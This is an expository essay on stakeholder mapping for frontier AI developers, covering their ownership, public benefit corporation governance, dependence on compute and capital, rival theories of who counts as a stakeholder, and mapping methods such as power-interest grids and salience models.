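# Stakeholder mapping for frontier AI developers: who has a stake, who has leverage, and how their interests conflict

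## Frontier AI companies and the groups around them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their decisions about what to build, whom to sell it to and how carefully to test it affect many people who have no say in them, while a much smaller number of people and organisations can influence them. A stakeholder map lists both groups, with an estimate of what each party wants and what it can do to get it. Management scholars have long disagreed about who counts as a stakeholder. For AI developers, it helps to start with who owns the companies, who governs them and what they depend on.

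"At or near the highest level" is a loose phrase, so lawmakers set a threshold they could measure. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large" frontier developers and have heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Because the threshold measures computation rather than ability, a company that found a way to train with much less computation could match the best models and stay below it. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, since it told a state agency to reconsider the definitions every year.

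### Who owns which developer

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company. Investors can't buy shares in DeepMind alone, so a shareholder who dislikes something it does also owns part of Google's search and advertising business. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, develops its models in-house. Anyone can buy Meta's shares, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI business of SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk controls.

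Founders can keep control of a company they mostly no longer own through dual-class stock, in which some shares carry far more votes than others. According to data cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

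The ownership of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is harder to establish. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and since a restructuring in October 2025 a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the board of the for-profit company. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, but those figures date from the restructuring and are almost certainly too high by now. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026): $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. If all of that money bought new shares, the three investors' purchases made up about 13% of the company, reducing the foundation's stake to a little under 23% and Microsoft's to between 23% and 24%. OpenAI expected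 more investors to join after that. As a private company, it doesn't have to keep the public informed about its shareholders' stakes, so any current figure is an estimate.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been easier to understand since it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon had 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, based on the company's final prospectus. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board.

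Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, tallied stakes like these in OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the firms with the largest holdings in the two companies also do business with them. Siegler guessed that the technology giants stop short of controlling positions only because control would raise red flags.

### Boards, fiduciary duties and public benefit corporations

In a typical American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company. The board hires the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest deals, but it leaves daily operations to managers. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, a body other than the ordinary shareholders picks most or all of the directors.

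Directors owe a fiduciary duty to the corporation and its stockholders, which means they must put those parties' interests ahead of their own. They must inform themselves properly before deciding (the duty of care) and must not use their position for private gain (the duty of loyalty). Many directors conclude that they must make the share price as high as possible, and this belief shapes what boards do. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales consider this belief mistaken, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) recounts.

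OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to reduce that pressure. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, this is a for-profit company whose charter names some benefit to people other than its stockholders. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Anthropic's named benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

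The statute makes the duty to balance fairly easy to meet. A director meets it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" that decision. A board would almost certainly pass this test whether it delayed a profitable model for another six months of safety testing or released it without the extra testing. The corporate form permits directors to weigh other things against profit but does very little to compel them to. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit, but it need not share that report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

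Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people whose interests they are supposed to weigh, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Someone living beside a data centre, or someone harmed by a model's advice, would have to sue under another law. Stockholders who sue must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. According to Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching texts, shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary Delaware corporation face no such minimum.

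The two thresholds are far apart for companies this size. At OpenAI's February valuation, including the new money, 2% of the shares would cost about $17 billion, so hardly anyone except its biggest backers could bring a case. At Anthropic, 2% was worth around $30 billion on the day it went public, but from that day the $2 million rule applied, and about 24,100 shares at the offer price were enough. A modest investment fund could hold that many, as could a few long-serving employees together. They would still have to persuade a judge that no sensible person would have approved the decision.

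### Pay in shares, and tender offers

AI companies pay their staff partly in stock. Employees receive shares, or rights to shares, which usually become theirs in instalments over several years, and those who leave early forfeit the rest. This saves a young company cash, gives employees a reason to stay, and gives them a direct interest in the company's valuation. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's co-founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it.

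Stock in a private company is wealth that one cannot easily spend, because no exchange trades it and the company normally restricts private sales. Hence the tender offer. The company organises a sale, open for a limited time and at a set price, in which outside investors or the company itself buy existing shares from staff and other holders. When outsiders do the buying, their money goes to the sellers and the company gets none of it. OpenAI's employees still depend on such sales to turn shares into cash. Anthropic's can use the stock market, subject to whatever waiting period their shares carry. (Lawyers also use "tender offer" for a takeover bid made directly to a company's shareholders, which is how *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses it.)

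A tender offer needs willing buyers. Employees know that if a crisis at the company scares buyers off shortly before the sale, they may be unable to put down a house deposit or retire early.

### Capital, computing power and people

Frontier developers depend on other parties more than most software companies do, partly because they need so many chips. A chip of the kind AI companies used in 2023 and 2024 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. One such chip would take about 8,000 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and 100,000 working together would take a month. Newer chips are faster, but developers also train far beyond the threshold, and they need still more chips to answer users' questions once a model is on sale.

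Computing power dominates Anthropic's accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The difference came from about $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice.

Its long-term commitments are far larger, although published totals vary. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the company's October filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put all computing commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion, and Rijo gives $895.4 billion from an amended version a week later. The larger totals presumably include the leases. $895.4 billion is about thirteen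 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and had $131 billion on hand. It still needs capital because it has signed contracts that only much higher sales, or more investors, can pay for. This gives investors leverage, because they can decline to put in more or ask for something in return.

Suppliers of computing power have leverage because few companies can provide it at the scale frontier developers need. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google through July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon through April 2036, and it owes both amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppliers also depend on developers to some extent. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's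 total. A supplier that earns that much from one customer would be reluctant to cut it off.

OpenAI said it needed "compute, distribution, and capital" to meet demand. Distribution means reaching customers, and the big cloud companies are intermediaries here too. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. In these marketplaces, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own business customers and keep a fee.

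OpenAI's list omits talent, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says AI startups rely "to an uncommon degree" on both talent and the resources of the technology giants. Few people have run training at the largest scale, and much of what they know isn't written down. A company with money can order more chips and wait, but it can't replace an experienced team that way. If the team leaves together, it may be working for a competitor within weeks.

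### Five groups

The parties around a frontier developer can be sorted into five groups. Employees can grow rich if the company's value rises, but if it takes a turn they oppose, they can lose their unvested shares or end up working on something they believe is wrong. Investors hope to multiply their money but may lose all of it. Partner platforms, which supply the developer with computing power or distribute its models, earn rent and sales fees but risk building data centres for a customer that later cannot pay. Governments stand to gain economic and military strength, but the technology could help attackers or escape its makers' control. The public gets useful tools and perhaps better medicine, but bears the accidents and job losses without being asked for its consent.

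These groups overlap. An employee with shares is also an investor, as is anyone whose pension fund holds Alphabet shares. A government may both regulate a developer and buy from it. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity meant to look after the public's interest in OpenAI, and it also held equity and share rights in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

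Amazon is the extreme case. It owns 14.6% of Anthropic and, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, roughly 5% of OpenAI. It supplies both companies with computing power, resells Claude for a fee and sells its own AI models, called Nova. If Anthropic delayed a new Claude model by three months for extra testing, Amazon might lose as a shareholder and would miss some reseller fees. Its computing revenue from Anthropic would barely change, since Anthropic owes the money regardless, and the team selling Nova would welcome the delay.

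## Who counts as a stakeholder

The modern use of "stakeholder" goes back to *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984), by the management scholar R. Edward Freeman. It defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect whether an organisation achieves its objectives, or who is affected by its pursuit of them. Either condition is enough, so a newspaper that could embarrass OpenAI qualifies even if nothing OpenAI does affects it. So does a translator who has lost work to ChatGPT and has no way to influence the company.

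Later writers found this too broad and added conditions. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) ranks stakeholders by whether they have a direct contract. People who influence AI systems without one, such as activists and people whose posts end up in training data, still count, but as "secondary" stakeholders. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps the firms and people in AI supply chains and counts only actors with "something at risk". It leaves regulators outside the chain, on the ground that they had so far done little to shape it. That would be a serious gap in a map of a frontier developer's stakeholders today, because California alone can tell a developer what to publish.

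*Stakeholder Theory*, a 2019 chapter that Freeman co-wrote with Phillips, Barney and others, gives a narrower account. It describes business as relationships among groups that have a legitimate interest in the firm and on whom the firm depends. Freeman's 1984 definition joined its two conditions with "or", while this one uses "and", so the translator no longer qualifies. The chapter advises drawing boundaries where they help managers.

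### Describing, predicting and judging

People disagree about who counts as a stakeholder partly because they use the idea for different purposes. Donaldson and Preston's *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation* (1995) distinguishes three kinds of claim. Descriptive claims are about how companies actually treat the groups around them, instrumental claims are about what a company gains by treating those groups well, and normative claims are about how it ought to treat them, whether or not it gains anything.

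Descriptive, instrumental and moral claims about stakeholders need different kinds of evidence. Interviews and meeting minutes can show whether a developer's managers ever discuss the pay of the contractors who label training data. An experiment can test whether better pay produces better labels. Whether the contractors deserve better pay even if the labels stay the same is a moral question that no experiment will settle. The distinction matters most when the answers differ. If underpaying labellers turned out not to reduce label quality, the instrumental case for raising their pay would fail, but the moral case would be unaffected.

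Donaldson and Preston thought the moral claim was the core of the theory. In *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, the business ethicist Robert Phillips tries to ground that claim in a principle of fair play adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls: those who accept the benefits of a cooperative effort take on obligations to the people who contribute to it. A company therefore owes something directly to its financiers, employees, customers and suppliers, and usually to the local community. Phillips calls these groups normative stakeholders.

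Competitors, the press and activist groups are at most derivative stakeholders. The company has no stakeholder obligations to them, but they can help or harm it and, through it, the people to whom it does have such obligations. Everyone else is a non-stakeholder, a category Phillips wanted to keep.

Normative stakeholders have moral priority, though managers don't always attend to them first. Phillips (2004), in *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory*, compares a manager to someone who works long hours for the sake of their family. A manager who spends a month fending off a hostile campaign may be protecting the staff, but if every month goes that way, one starts to doubt the manager's commitment to them.

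### If everyone is a stakeholder

Phillips wanted a category of non-stakeholders because a term that covers everyone is empty. For most companies this is a debating point, since a regional bakery affects a limited number of people. For a company whose technology reaches everywhere, it has to be taken seriously. The argument runs as follows:

1. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a company's objectives or whom the company's pursuit of them affects.
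2. Frontier AI affects everyone, or soon will, through their work, the information they rely on and the chance of a catastrophe.
3. So everyone is a stakeholder in every frontier developer.
4. A label that fits everyone cannot tell a manager whom to consult or whose interests to put first.
5. So the label is useless.

Phillips avoids this problem by replacing the definition, which shortens the list but removes some people with a great deal to lose. A farmer in a country where no frontier model is on sale could still die in an epidemic that someone engineered with a model's help. Phillips would not count the farmer as a stakeholder, because the farmer has contributed nothing to the developer and cannot threaten it. Phillips's answer is that stakeholder obligations are only a part of morality, and a company can have a duty not to harm people who aren't its stakeholders. That is reasonable as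 ethics, but a stakeholder map based on this definition would omit some of the largest losses.

One could instead require a large enough effect. Designers who practise value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology from the start, ran into the same problem with a definition much like Freeman's. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these designers responded by singling out "key" stakeholders, whom the technology significantly implicates, and left each researcher a lot of discretion to judge who those are. The test is easier to apply to one decision at a time, because frontier AI as a whole may well affect everyone, but most of the decisions that developers make do not. If Anthropic raises its prices for business customers, the effect on the farmer is negligible. If it is deciding whether to release a model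 that could help someone build a biological weapon, the farmer has as much at stake as anyone in San Francisco.

The term "stakeholder" can be useful even if it applies to everyone, because a map can record how much each party stands to gain or lose. Scholars also commonly rank stakeholders' claims by power, legitimacy and urgency. The objection that the term covers everyone therefore succeeds against a bare list of stakeholders, but it is much weaker against a map that shows the size of each stake.

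Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues worry instead that a broad definition brings in the wrong people. They imagine software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison gains if the software overestimates the risk, because more people go to prison. The software affects the owner, so the owner counts as a stakeholder. Value-sensitive design holds that designers should value every stakeholder's perspective, which most people would find absurd in the prison owner's case.

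Ajmani and colleagues blame the definition and want one that separates moral claims from financial ones. A risk test wouldn't do that, since the owner has capital at risk. But the other premise, that a stakeholder's perspective deserves some weight, looks at least as doubtful. An owner who profits from bad predictions might lobby courts to adopt the software. It would help designers to know that, and they can put the owner on the map without giving those profits any weight.

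### Six hard cases

The table applies four of these tests to parties around a frontier developer.

| Party | Affects or affected (Freeman) | Direct contract | Something at risk | Owed fairness (Phillips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Yes | Not as a rival | Yes | No, derivative at most |
| Author whose book was used in training | Yes | Only if licensed | Yes | Unclear |
| Contractor who labels data | Yes | Often not | Yes | Yes |
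| Resident beside a data centre | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
| People not yet born | Yes | No | Yes, but they cannot act | No |
| AI system | Only if things can be stakeholders | No | Only if it has interests | Unclear |

Critics of the broad definition often bring up rivals. One, writing for the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a company's success hurts its competitors and asks whether that gives them a stake. Under Freeman's definition, it does. Phillips's approach seems right for developers, which should watch their rivals closely but have no duty to look after them. A rival that is also a supplier, as Google is to Anthropic, needs a separate entry on the map for each role.

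The author is harder, because Phillips has worded the principle in two ways. In the 2004 article, a company owes fairness to groups from which it "has voluntarily accepted benefits". A developer that chose to train on a novel has done that. The book, however, denies activists and the natural environment normative status partly because they have not voluntarily contributed anything, and a novelist whom nobody asked has not either. On that reading, a developer that took a book without asking would owe its author less, as a stakeholder, than one that paid for a licence. A principle of fairness shouldn't reward that, so the 2004 wording is the better one. (The author may have a claim under copyright law in any case.)

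Many labellers work through outsourcing firms, so a labeller may have worked on a model for months without a contract with its developer. Under the contract test, whether that labeller counts as a stakeholder depends on how the developer arranged its purchasing. Phillips, Barney and colleagues observe that companies increasingly dictate how their suppliers treat their own workers, which makes it hard to say who is outside the firm. A developer that can set a labeller's working conditions through a supplier can hardly claim to have no relationship with that labeller.

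It is harder to decide which company the resident has a claim against. Phillips normally counts local communities as stakeholders, but many developers rent their computing power. The company that accepts the town's water, roads and grid connection may therefore be a cloud provider, while the resident knows the developer that ordered the capacity only from the news. The risk test works better here because the noise and the electricity bill are the same whoever owns the building.

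People not yet born cannot contribute to a company or threaten it. Phillips counts some groups as proxies, giving derivative status to those who press a cause that a company's legitimate stakeholders care about. If this reasoning were extended to future people, they would matter to a developer only as much as its present staff, customers and neighbours care about them. Anthropic's charter goes further, since "the long-term benefit of humanity" surely includes people born in 2080, who would fail both the contract test and Phillips's.

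An AI system can affect its developer's objectives, since a model that misbehaves loses the company customers. A faulty cooling pump can do the same, but nobody counts it as a stakeholder because it has no interests, meaning that nothing can go well or badly for it. Whether any AI system has interests is unresolved. Phillips's principle doesn't avoid this question, because "voluntarily" is hard to apply to a model that the company trained to do the work. If AI systems do have interests, Phillips's scheme would most naturally cover them under the duties he thinks companies may owe to non-human entities regardless of who their stakeholders are.

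### Whom directors should serve

Putting a party on a stakeholder map doesn't commit anyone to working for it. Freeman and William Evan once went further. *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business* describes their theory, in which a firm's managers have a fiduciary obligation to act as the stakeholders' agents. The economist Milton Friedman is a good example of someone who can reject this theory completely and still need a map.

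Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is, he wrote, spending other people's money, in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds without having been elected to do either. Friedman added that knowing how to run a company doesn't make executives experts on inflation or poverty. He also thought they might not be able to keep spending this way, since shareholders can fire them and customers and staff can leave. Even a manager who fully agreed with Friedman would therefore want a stakeholder map to show the leverage these groups have.

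Friedman's argument applies most directly to Alphabet and Meta. If Alphabet delayed a profitable model for testing that neither the law nor its long-run interest required, Friedman would say it was taxing its shareholders. But he accepted that people might found a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital or a school, and that its managers would then owe their loyalty to that purpose. By that reasoning, OpenAI's managers owed their loyalty to its charitable mission while it was purely a nonprofit. Anthropic is in between, because its investors bought shares in a company whose charter commits it to balancing their returns against something else. They can hardly call it a tax when the company does so, though they might still object to how much of their returns it gives up.

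Phillips argues that shareholders own shares but nobody owns the firm itself. In his view, a firm can be run without an owner, just as a church or a university can.

Phillips's argument doesn't address Friedman's main point, that shareholders appoint managers on the understanding that the managers will act for them. Hart and Zingales have a better reply, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises. Friedman assumes that a company can make the money and let its shareholders do good with it, but preventing harm often costs much less than undoing it. Not burning coal, for example, costs less than scrubbing the pollution out of the air afterwards. Likewise, a shareholder who gives every dividend to safety research can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Hart and Zingales still want companies to serve shareholders, but they include what shareholders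 care about besides money.

The economist Michael Jensen objected on practical grounds that a manager with many goals can't be held accountable for any of them. Suppose a developer can release a model now, which pleases investors and customers, or in six months, which is safer for the public. A chief executive told to serve all three groups can defend either choice. The instruction would guide the decision only if it specified how to weigh the groups' interests, such as how much revenue a given reduction in risk is worth. Phillips admits there is no formula for this, and suggests that a group's voice should grow with its contribution. At a frontier developer, that would give investors and chip suppliers a great deal of say and the farmer very little.

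Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, reach a similar conclusion out of concern for employees, customers and the environment. They think relying on directors to protect these groups will backfire. Corporate leaders have strong incentives not to benefit them beyond what serves shareholder value. Letting leaders weigh everyone's interests makes them harder to hold to account, and hoping that companies will restrain themselves delays laws that would force them to.

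In August 2019, members of the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, signed a promise to run their companies for all stakeholders. Among other evidence, Bebchuk and Tallarita found that most signatories had not sought their boards' approval, before or after, and that their companies' governance guidelines mostly still put shareholders first. This is good evidence that the signatories planned no great change, but weaker evidence about how they treated their workers, since a chief executive who thought the company already treated workers well would also have seen no need to consult the board.

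Savitt and Kovvali (2021), in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, reply that business leaders already pay too much attention to share prices and quarterly earnings, and that this harms their companies and society. They want a model that permits directors to consider other interests. They concede that it won't solve every problem, but say that doing nothing should not be an option. But Bebchuk and Tallarita do propose action, in the form of labour laws, consumer protection and carbon taxes. Savitt and Kovvali's argument is stronger if such laws are slow to arrive, because directors have to make decisions in the meantime.

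OpenAI and Anthropic are an unusual test of this dispute because their ordinary shareholders do not choose the board. Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument about incentives fits companies where shareholders do, so there is one less reason to expect directors at OpenAI and Anthropic to favour shareholders. But employees, customers and neighbours still cannot vote a director out, so the directors are no more accountable to them.

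## How to draw a stakeholder map

People who disagree about whom directors should serve can still agree that it helps to know what each party wants and what it could do. Bryson (2004), in *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques*, describes fifteen ways of finding out, none of which needs much more than flip charts, marker pens and sticky labels. Bryson wrote for managers of public bodies, but most of the techniques suit companies just as well. The case for bothering rests partly on a study by Paul Nutt of 400 strategic decisions. Half of them failed, in large part because the people deciding had overlooked the interests of key stakeholders or information those stakeholders held. (A neglected stakeholder is easier to spot after a decision has failed than before, so Nutt's figure may flatter the method.)

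A procedure based largely on these techniques has six steps:

1. Fix one decision.
2. List the parties that can affect it or that it affects.
3. State what each party wants.
4. Estimate what each party can do.
5. Record the links between parties.
6. Revise the map when events change the answers.

### One decision at a time

Bryson advises stating the purpose of an analysis before starting it. For a frontier developer, the most useful purpose is to inform a single decision, worded so that anyone could tell afterwards which option was chosen. "Whether to release the new model on 1 March or 1 June" is specific enough, while "safety" is too vague.

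A map of one decision is more useful than a map of a whole company because few parties have a single attitude to a company. An engineer may want the company to release its model quickly but refuse a military contract. On a company map, that engineer appears once, perhaps as "broadly supportive", which is wrong about the contract and too vague to help with the release. Power also varies between decisions. A cloud provider that could delay a training run may have no influence over who joins the board. A map of one decision also implies predictions about what each party will do by a certain date, so its author can later check its accuracy.

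Mapping one decision at a time can miss slow changes. Ten decisions might each have a negligible effect on the people living near a data centre but together transform their town. Bryson describes a diagram that helps with this. The team puts several issues on a wall, arranges the parties around them, and draws an arrow from each party to every issue in which it has a stake, labelled with what the party wants. This makes it easier to spot a party with ten small arrows, or opponents on one issue who could be allies on another.

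### Parties, wants and powers

Bryson suggests that a small group first list the parties in private, then show the list to a larger meeting and ask who is missing from the room. People tend to think first of those they already deal with, so the larger meeting is more likely than the small group to name contract labellers and data-centre neighbours. How many people to involve is a matter of judgment, as Bryson admits that there are no firm rules and little good evidence.

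Broad labels can hide conflicts. "Employees", for example, covers both safety researchers who may want a delay and sales staff who may dread one. A group is worth splitting if its members would act differently on the decision at hand. Otherwise, the longer list only makes the map harder to read.

In the third step, the team takes a separate sheet of paper for each party and lists the criteria that party would use to judge the organisation. The team then adds a green, yellow or red dot to show how well it thinks the party would say the organisation is doing. When a US state's department of natural resources tried this, its staff saw that their strategies ignored important stakeholders and that those stakeholders were refusing to accept it.

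A stakeholder map is weak where it relies on the team's guesses, so it helps to write the evidence beside each entry, such as a contract or a public statement, and to label the guesses. A party's demands can also differ from what it hopes to gain. A rival that calls for stricter testing of a new model may fear for the public or its own market share, and quite possibly both.

A stakeholder map estimates what a party can do by listing its sources of power. These include things it can give or withhold, such as money and votes, and penalties it can impose, such as a regulator's fines. For an AI developer's stakeholders, the list would also include resigning, objecting in public and cutting off supplies. The estimate should allow for how much using the power would harm the party itself. For instance, a cloud provider's threat to cut off its largest customer is weak because the provider would lose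 that customer's revenue.

### The power-interest grid

The most common way to summarise these estimates is a grid with power on one axis and interest on the other. The Open University's *Successful IT systems*, a free online course, credits the grid to Mendelow (1991). Bryson uses a version by Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann, who named the four cells. The advice in the table comes from a University of Birmingham guide to managing change. The examples are for a developer deciding whether to delay a model by three months.

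| Cell | Power | Interest | Usual advice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | High | High | Engage closely and influence actively | Employees about to sell shares |
| Context setters | High | Low | Keep satisfied | Cloud partner that earns its rent either way |
| Subjects | Low | High | Keep informed | People whom a misused model could harm |
| Crowd | Low | Low | Monitor with minimum effort | Customers who use only an older model |

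Bryson uses "interest" in the political sense of having something to gain or lose, not in the sense of curiosity. The usual advice, "keep informed," fits curiosity better. It suits a customer waiting for the new model, but it is inadequate for someone the model could help to kill. A farmer who might die in an engineered epidemic has a great deal at stake and has probably never heard of the decision.

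The grid also doesn't show which side each party is on, so two players in the same cell may want opposite things. Bryson describes a variant that replaces interest with support or opposition. The team draws it once for each way of describing the problem, then looks for the description with the most strong supporters and the fewest strong opponents. A manager who wants the delay might find that "three more months of testing" wins more support than "missing the spring launch". This use of the map is a little cynical, though the manager's opponents can do the same.

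### Power, legitimacy and urgency

In 1997, the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a model of salience, the priority that managers give to a party's claim. They argued that salience rises with how many of three attributes managers believe the party has. *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) reviews the model and two decades of research on it.

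A party has power if it can impose its will on the company by force or threats (including lawsuits), by granting or withholding resources, or by symbolic influence such as public shaming. It has legitimacy if people see its claim as proper by the norms of their society. Its claim is urgent if the party finds delay unacceptable and the matter is important to it. A customer who is angry about a slow website meets only the first of these two conditions.

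If each of the three attributes is either present or absent, there are eight combinations. Managers don't treat a party with none of the attributes as a stakeholder, which leaves seven classes.

| Class | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Predicted salience | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Yes | No | No | Low | Chip supplier with no claim or view on the release date |
| Discretionary | No | Yes | No | Low | Charity that gets free access to the models |
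| Demanding | No | No | Yes | Low | Stranger who emails daily asking for early access |
| Dominant | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate | Cloud partner that earns its rent either way |
| Dangerous | Yes | No | Yes | Moderate | Hackers who threaten to leak the model |
| Dependent | No | Yes | Yes | Moderate | People whom a misused model could harm |
| Definitive | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Employees about to sell shares |

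The classes help identify what a party would need to be heard. People a model could harm lack only power, so a powerful ally could make their claim definitive.

But the model only describes whose claims get attention, so it can't be used to decide whose claims deserve it. It gives the hackers the same salience as the people they might hurt, which may well be accurate for an AI company in a crisis.

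The model has done fairly well as a description. Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999), in *Who matters to CEOs*, used data from the chief executives of 80 large American firms and found strong support for the link between the attributes and salience. Two of the three researchers had helped create the model, but others have since tested it. Of the 57 studies that Khurram and colleagues review, 13 tested the link at a single point in time, and all 13 were broadly favourable. Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, essentially repeated the 1999 study with small-business managers, and their results only partly matched the original.

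Surveys are a rather weak test here. An executive who has just rated shareholders as the top priority is unlikely to then call them powerless, so the answers may agree partly because people like to be consistent. Evidence of what companies did is more convincing. A 2007 study by David, Bloom and Hillman found that managers were more likely to settle a claim filed by shareholders who had power, legitimacy and urgency. Another 2007 study, by Mattingly, found that firms cooperated more with parties that had power and legitimacy, while they communicated with those that had urgency. If so, a party with only an urgent claim may get a reply but no cooperation, and counting attributes hides that difference.

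Researchers also disagree about the attributes themselves. Some consider urgency the key to salience, and others think it irrelevant to deciding who is a stakeholder. Eesley and Lenox, whose work Khurram and colleagues discuss, separate the party from its claim, since a respectable organisation can make a dubious demand. This distinction is useful for mapping an AI developer's stakeholders. A cloud partner can rightly expect to be paid on time, but a demand that the developer skip its safety tests would have little legitimacy, whoever made it.

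The procedure ends with revision because stakeholders' attributes change. Press coverage, for example, can make a claim urgent overnight. Parent and Deephouse found that most of the stakeholders they followed moved between the definitive, dominant and dormant classes. Khurram and colleagues count 14 studies of such changes, but none that measured the statistical link between attributes and salience at several points in time. Changes in attributes plausibly lead to changes in salience, but the evidence for this comes mostly from case studies.

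### Links between parties

A grid doesn't show how the parties influence one another, so Bryson recommends an influence diagram. The team starts from the finished grid, draws an arrow from each party to the parties it influences, decides the main direction of each arrow, and then looks for the most central party.

The management scholar Timothy Rowley argued in 1997 that a company's position depends on the whole network around it. Khurram and colleagues explain that later work on salience took up two of the network's properties, density and centrality. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Five parties can form ten pairs, so if three pairs are in regular contact, the density is 0.3. In a dense network, news of a private deal with one party soon reaches the rest, so the company will find it harder to play them off against one another.

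Centrality is how well placed a party is in the network, and its simplest measure is the number of links the party has. A central party gains power because it can grant or deny others access to one another. For example, a cloud company that resells a developer's models sits between the developer and thousands of business customers, some of whom the developer may not know.

Links can give influence to a party that seems to have none. Jeurissen (2004), one of the studies that Khurram and colleagues review, describes how Dutch financial institutions came to pressure the engineering company IHC Caland over its operations in Burma. The institutions had power over the company and a legitimate claim on it, but did not press the matter until campaign groups pushed them to. A grid drawn beforehand would probably have placed the campaigners among the subjects, with the advice to keep them informed.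 An influence diagram would at least have had an arrow from the campaigners to the institutions. Some scholars would go further and score coalitions instead of single parties.

### Reading positions from public comments

Public comments on a government policy show what many parties want, or at least what they are willing to say they want. In February 2025, the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should contain, and in April it published 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, uses these responses to map positions on AI policy.

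They read 45 responses closely, including 16 from large technology companies, and had a language model classify the full set. Their prompt told the model to assign each submitter to Big Tech, Small Tech (which included venture capital firms) or civil society. It then had to pick a main and a secondary worldview from six:

- Accelerationists want speed and little regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates stress fairness and accountability.
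- Open AI innovators favour open models and shared data.
- Safety advocates worry most about catastrophic risks.
- Public interest AI stands for rights, consent and equal access.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

The model also wrote a one-sentence reason for each choice and flagged comments for removal if they were unserious, off-topic or too vague. Removing these 485 comments left 9,583, of which 16 came from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from civil society.

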